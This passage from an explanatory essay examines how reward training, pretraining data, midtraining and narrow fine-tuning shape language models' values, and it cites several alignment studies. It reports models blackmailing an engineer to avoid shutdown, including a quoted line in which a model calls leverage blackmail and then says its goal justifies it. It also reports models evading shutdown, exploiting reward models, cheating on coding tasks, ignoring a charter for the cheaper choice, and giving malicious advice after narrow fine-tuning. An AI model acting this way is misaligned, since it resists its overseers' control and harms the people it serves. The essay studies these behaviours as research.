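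However, nobody has observed a satisfactory reply. Developers stipulate one because they want it, just as the designer of the heated room stipulated warmth. The reward enters the mathematics as evidence, but it works as an added preference. Korbak and colleagues themselves draw the link to active inference.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply a probability of 0.9 and a harmless one 0.1, and the harmless reply earns 4β more reward. The weights are 0.9 for the harmful reply and 0.1 × e⁴, or 5.46, for the harmless one, so the harmless reply's probability rises to about 86%. If the harmless reply's reward is zero and the harmful reply's is −4β, the free energy falls from 3.60 nats for the original model to 2.15. This remainder is −ln Z, the surprise of getting a satisfactory reply from the original model.

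### What remains, and what a mistaken reward does

About one reply in seven is still harmful after this training, even though the optimisation was perfect and the reward was right. The harmless reply would need a reward advantage of about 6.8β to reduce the harmful share to 1%, and about 16β to reduce it to one in a million. No finite reward removes the harmful reply altogether.

The remainder depends as much on the original model as on the reward. The table shows the chance of a harmful reply after training, first when the harmless reply earns 4β more reward than the harmful one, and then when the harmful reply earns 4β more.

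| Harmful replies before training | Reward favours the harmless reply | Reward favours the harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 86% |

A developer can rule out some texts by setting their probability to zero while keeping the relative probabilities of the rest. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. This is feasible because a program can check each text for curse words before sending it, but a cruel letter without curse words would pass.

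The last column of the table shows what happens if the people who compare replies prefer the wrong one. They might prefer confident but dangerous medical advice, and training would reinforce it as efficiently as good advice. Korbak and colleagues note that reward models are imperfect proxies which a language model can learn to exploit. They add that in two well-known projects the people comparing texts agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time, and that the companies recruited them from a few countries. The penalty for moving away from the original model limits how far such errors can spread, but it does not correct them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports experiments in which explicit penalties achieved a higher measured reward for a given distance from the original model, but did no better at giving people what they actually wanted.

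### Changing the text a model learns from

If the original model were less inclined to harm, less of that inclination would remain after training with the same reward. Developers can try to achieve this by changing the pretraining data, most simply by removing dangerous material. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes 6.9-billion-parameter models whose developers had filtered knowledge useful for biological attacks out of the pretraining data. The models still resisted malicious training on such material after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

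Filtering suits instructions for making a weapon, but it suits accounts of cruelty less well, because a model that has never read about a massacre cannot explain why it was wrong. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) therefore combines filtering with rewriting, which keeps historical and scientific information but adds an explanation of the harm.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about AI affects how a model behaves when it plays an AI assistant. Much of what people write about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes machines that deceive their makers. A model that has learned to expect this of AI may then act deceptively as an assistant.

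They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. They then asked each model 4,174 questions that offered a choice between two actions, such as accepting a shutdown or evading it. The synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 tested whether the effect carried over to new scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any assistant training.

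| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that the added documents often show an AI considering the wrong action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model had read very little about such choices. The evidence that ordinary text does damage is weaker than the evidence that good examples help. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so scores of 45% and 51% may partly reflect a small model's failure to tell the options apart.

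### Does the new prior survive?

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same assistant training, using example conversations and pairs of better and worse replies. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time and the ordinary model 34%. The model trained on bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one. It may have learned to represent bad behaviour more clearly, which would have made that behaviour easier to train away. Adding the good documents only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. All the good-example models scored two to four percentage points lower on average on tests of general ability.

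In March 2026, OpenAI repeated part of this experiment on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini, in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* The researchers trained versions of the model on 230,000 of the good documents, 230,000 of the bad ones or neither. They did this after pretraining, at a stage called *midtraining*, and then trained the models to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. On Tice's questions, the models still differed in the expected order, but by less. On tests based on realistic conversations, the good and bad documents mostly had similar effects, and models trained on either kind usually did better than those trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, with opportunities to cheat on impossible coding tasks or break rules in secret, their average scores did not differ significantly.

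Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, report a more lasting effect in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They studied fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They suspected that when safety training had not covered such a situation, the model continued the story as AI characters in its pretraining text would. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

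They trained models on stories about admirable AI and documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have. With enough of this material, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement persisted through subsequent reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

The two companies' results are compatible because their training differed. Anthropic's documents gave reasons and described a whole character, and its later training rewarded the kind of conduct they described. OpenAI's documents described single choices, and its later training had nothing to do with ethics. Both companies tested their own models with their own methods, so neither result shows which of these differences mattered most.

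Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined what happens when later training conflicts with the prior. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They midtrained a model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required. When the two later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when they replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew against the charter.

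A rough Bayesian calculation suggests why so few examples had such a large effect, although real training does not follow Bayes' rule exactly. The 8,028 ambiguous assignments fit both motives equally well, so they leave the odds between them unchanged. If midtraining put the odds at a million to one in favour of the charter, and an agent that wants to save money is twice as likely to produce each conflicting example as one motivated by the charter, then twenty of the 164 conflicting examples would make the odds roughly even.

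Midtraining also helped less with rules that the later examples did not demonstrate. It raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* predicts that later training will matter more for an AI's values as it uses a growing share of computing power, but acknowledges that no formal argument connects that share to its effect on values. The voyages suggest that the amount of training may matter less than whether the examples distinguish one motive from another.

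### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Later training can also change far more than developers intend. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers now call this *emergent misalignment*.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on bad advice in fields including health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 questions in each. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Models trained on correct advice did not become misaligned. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers, without showing it any examples, also caused the effect.

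One explanation is that a model learns many characters in pretraining and that assistant training selects one of them. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) calls this the persona selection model. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.99 that it is writing for a helpful adviser and 0.01 that it is writing for a malicious one. The helpful adviser gives bad car advice 2% of the time and the malicious one 60%, so each bad answer multiplies the odds of malice by 30. After two such answers, the probability of malice is about 90%, whether the question is about cars or money. If the model's prior had given more weight to honest but ignorant mechanics, the same answers might have taught it only to give bad advice about cars.

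Studies of the models' internal activity support part of this account. Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a network's activity into simpler features, and found one associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), blocking a group of similar directions in the activity of a 14-billion-parameter model cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking random directions had no effect. However, the block also prevented the model from learning the narrow task, so its effect was not limited to misalignment.

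Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the source of these features. The documents that activated them most were often stories about villains and domination. Training on those stories did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on model-written questions and answers with the same content clearly changed their behaviour. They conclude that the form of a response, or the phrasing typical of a model, plays an important part. Perhaps a model learns about villains from a villain's speech in a novel, but learns about the assistant when the same speech appears in an assistant's reply.

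*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead attributes the effect to the erosion of earlier safety training. Erosion cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also produced the effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

They found that about 200 harmless examples could undo the misalignment caused by insecure code. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes later experiments in which, after harmless training, the misalignment no longer showed in general tests but still appeared on prompts that resembled the original training data. Inspecting the data may not be enough to prevent misalignment. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a model became misaligned after training on number sequences generated by a misaligned model, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations,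 such as 666.

### Representing a norm and acting on it

These experiments support two readings of where a language model's ethics come from. On the first, developers have to add the ethical content. The pretraining loss scores predictions about a cruel guard and a kind one in the same way, and the resulting model can play either a villain or a nurse. Developers then have to choose rewards and write a constitution that favour the nurse.

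On the other reading, human text already contains much moral knowledge, and a model learns it by learning to predict that text. To predict how a story about a betrayal will continue, a model has to represent that the betrayed friend will feel wronged and that the traitor may be ashamed. The formula for q* partly supports this reading, because a reward can only reweight replies that the original model might produce. If a kind reply has zero probability under p, its probability stays at zero however large the reward.

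Kutasov and colleagues' most efficient training data also fits the second reading. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which an AI refused to do something unethical lowered its average misalignment in three scenarios only from 22% to 15%. When the examples included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set, in which users faced the dilemmas and the AI advised them, lowered it to about 1%. Claude had drafted that advice and revised it against the constitution, and without the revision the rate was 19%. The model could therefore recognise and explain better conduct than it reliably showed. Pretraining alone does not explain this ability, because Claude had already been through safety training.

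The second reading seems broadly right about what a model knows, and the first about how it chooses which rules to follow. A model learns what people have written about right and wrong, including the rules of a village council where women do not speak. It can learn both those rules and the arguments against them, but lowering its prediction loss does not determine which it should follow.

A model can also represent a norm without acting on it, much as a possessor in the food-sharing experiment could observe its partner's hunger without passing the food. The two charter-trained models that Baines and colleagues compared had similar knowledge of the charter and endorsed it at similar rates in conversation, but one followed it 90% of the time and the other 13%. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model often cited the charter in its reasoning and then picked the cheapest crew.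 In reasoning quoted by Kutasov and colleagues, a model writes that using an engineer's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail" and then concludes that its goal justifies it.

This is consistent with accurate prediction of human text. People condemn blackmail in essays and characters commit it in thrillers, so a model that predicts both accurately will disapprove of blackmail when asked its opinion and may commit it when the plot calls for it. Its opinions can still be informative, since those of Kutasov and colleagues' models that gave better answers about their values also tended to blackmail less. But the charter-trained models show that this relationship can fail after a change to 2% of the examples, so developers also have to test what a model does when it has something to gain by breaking the rule.
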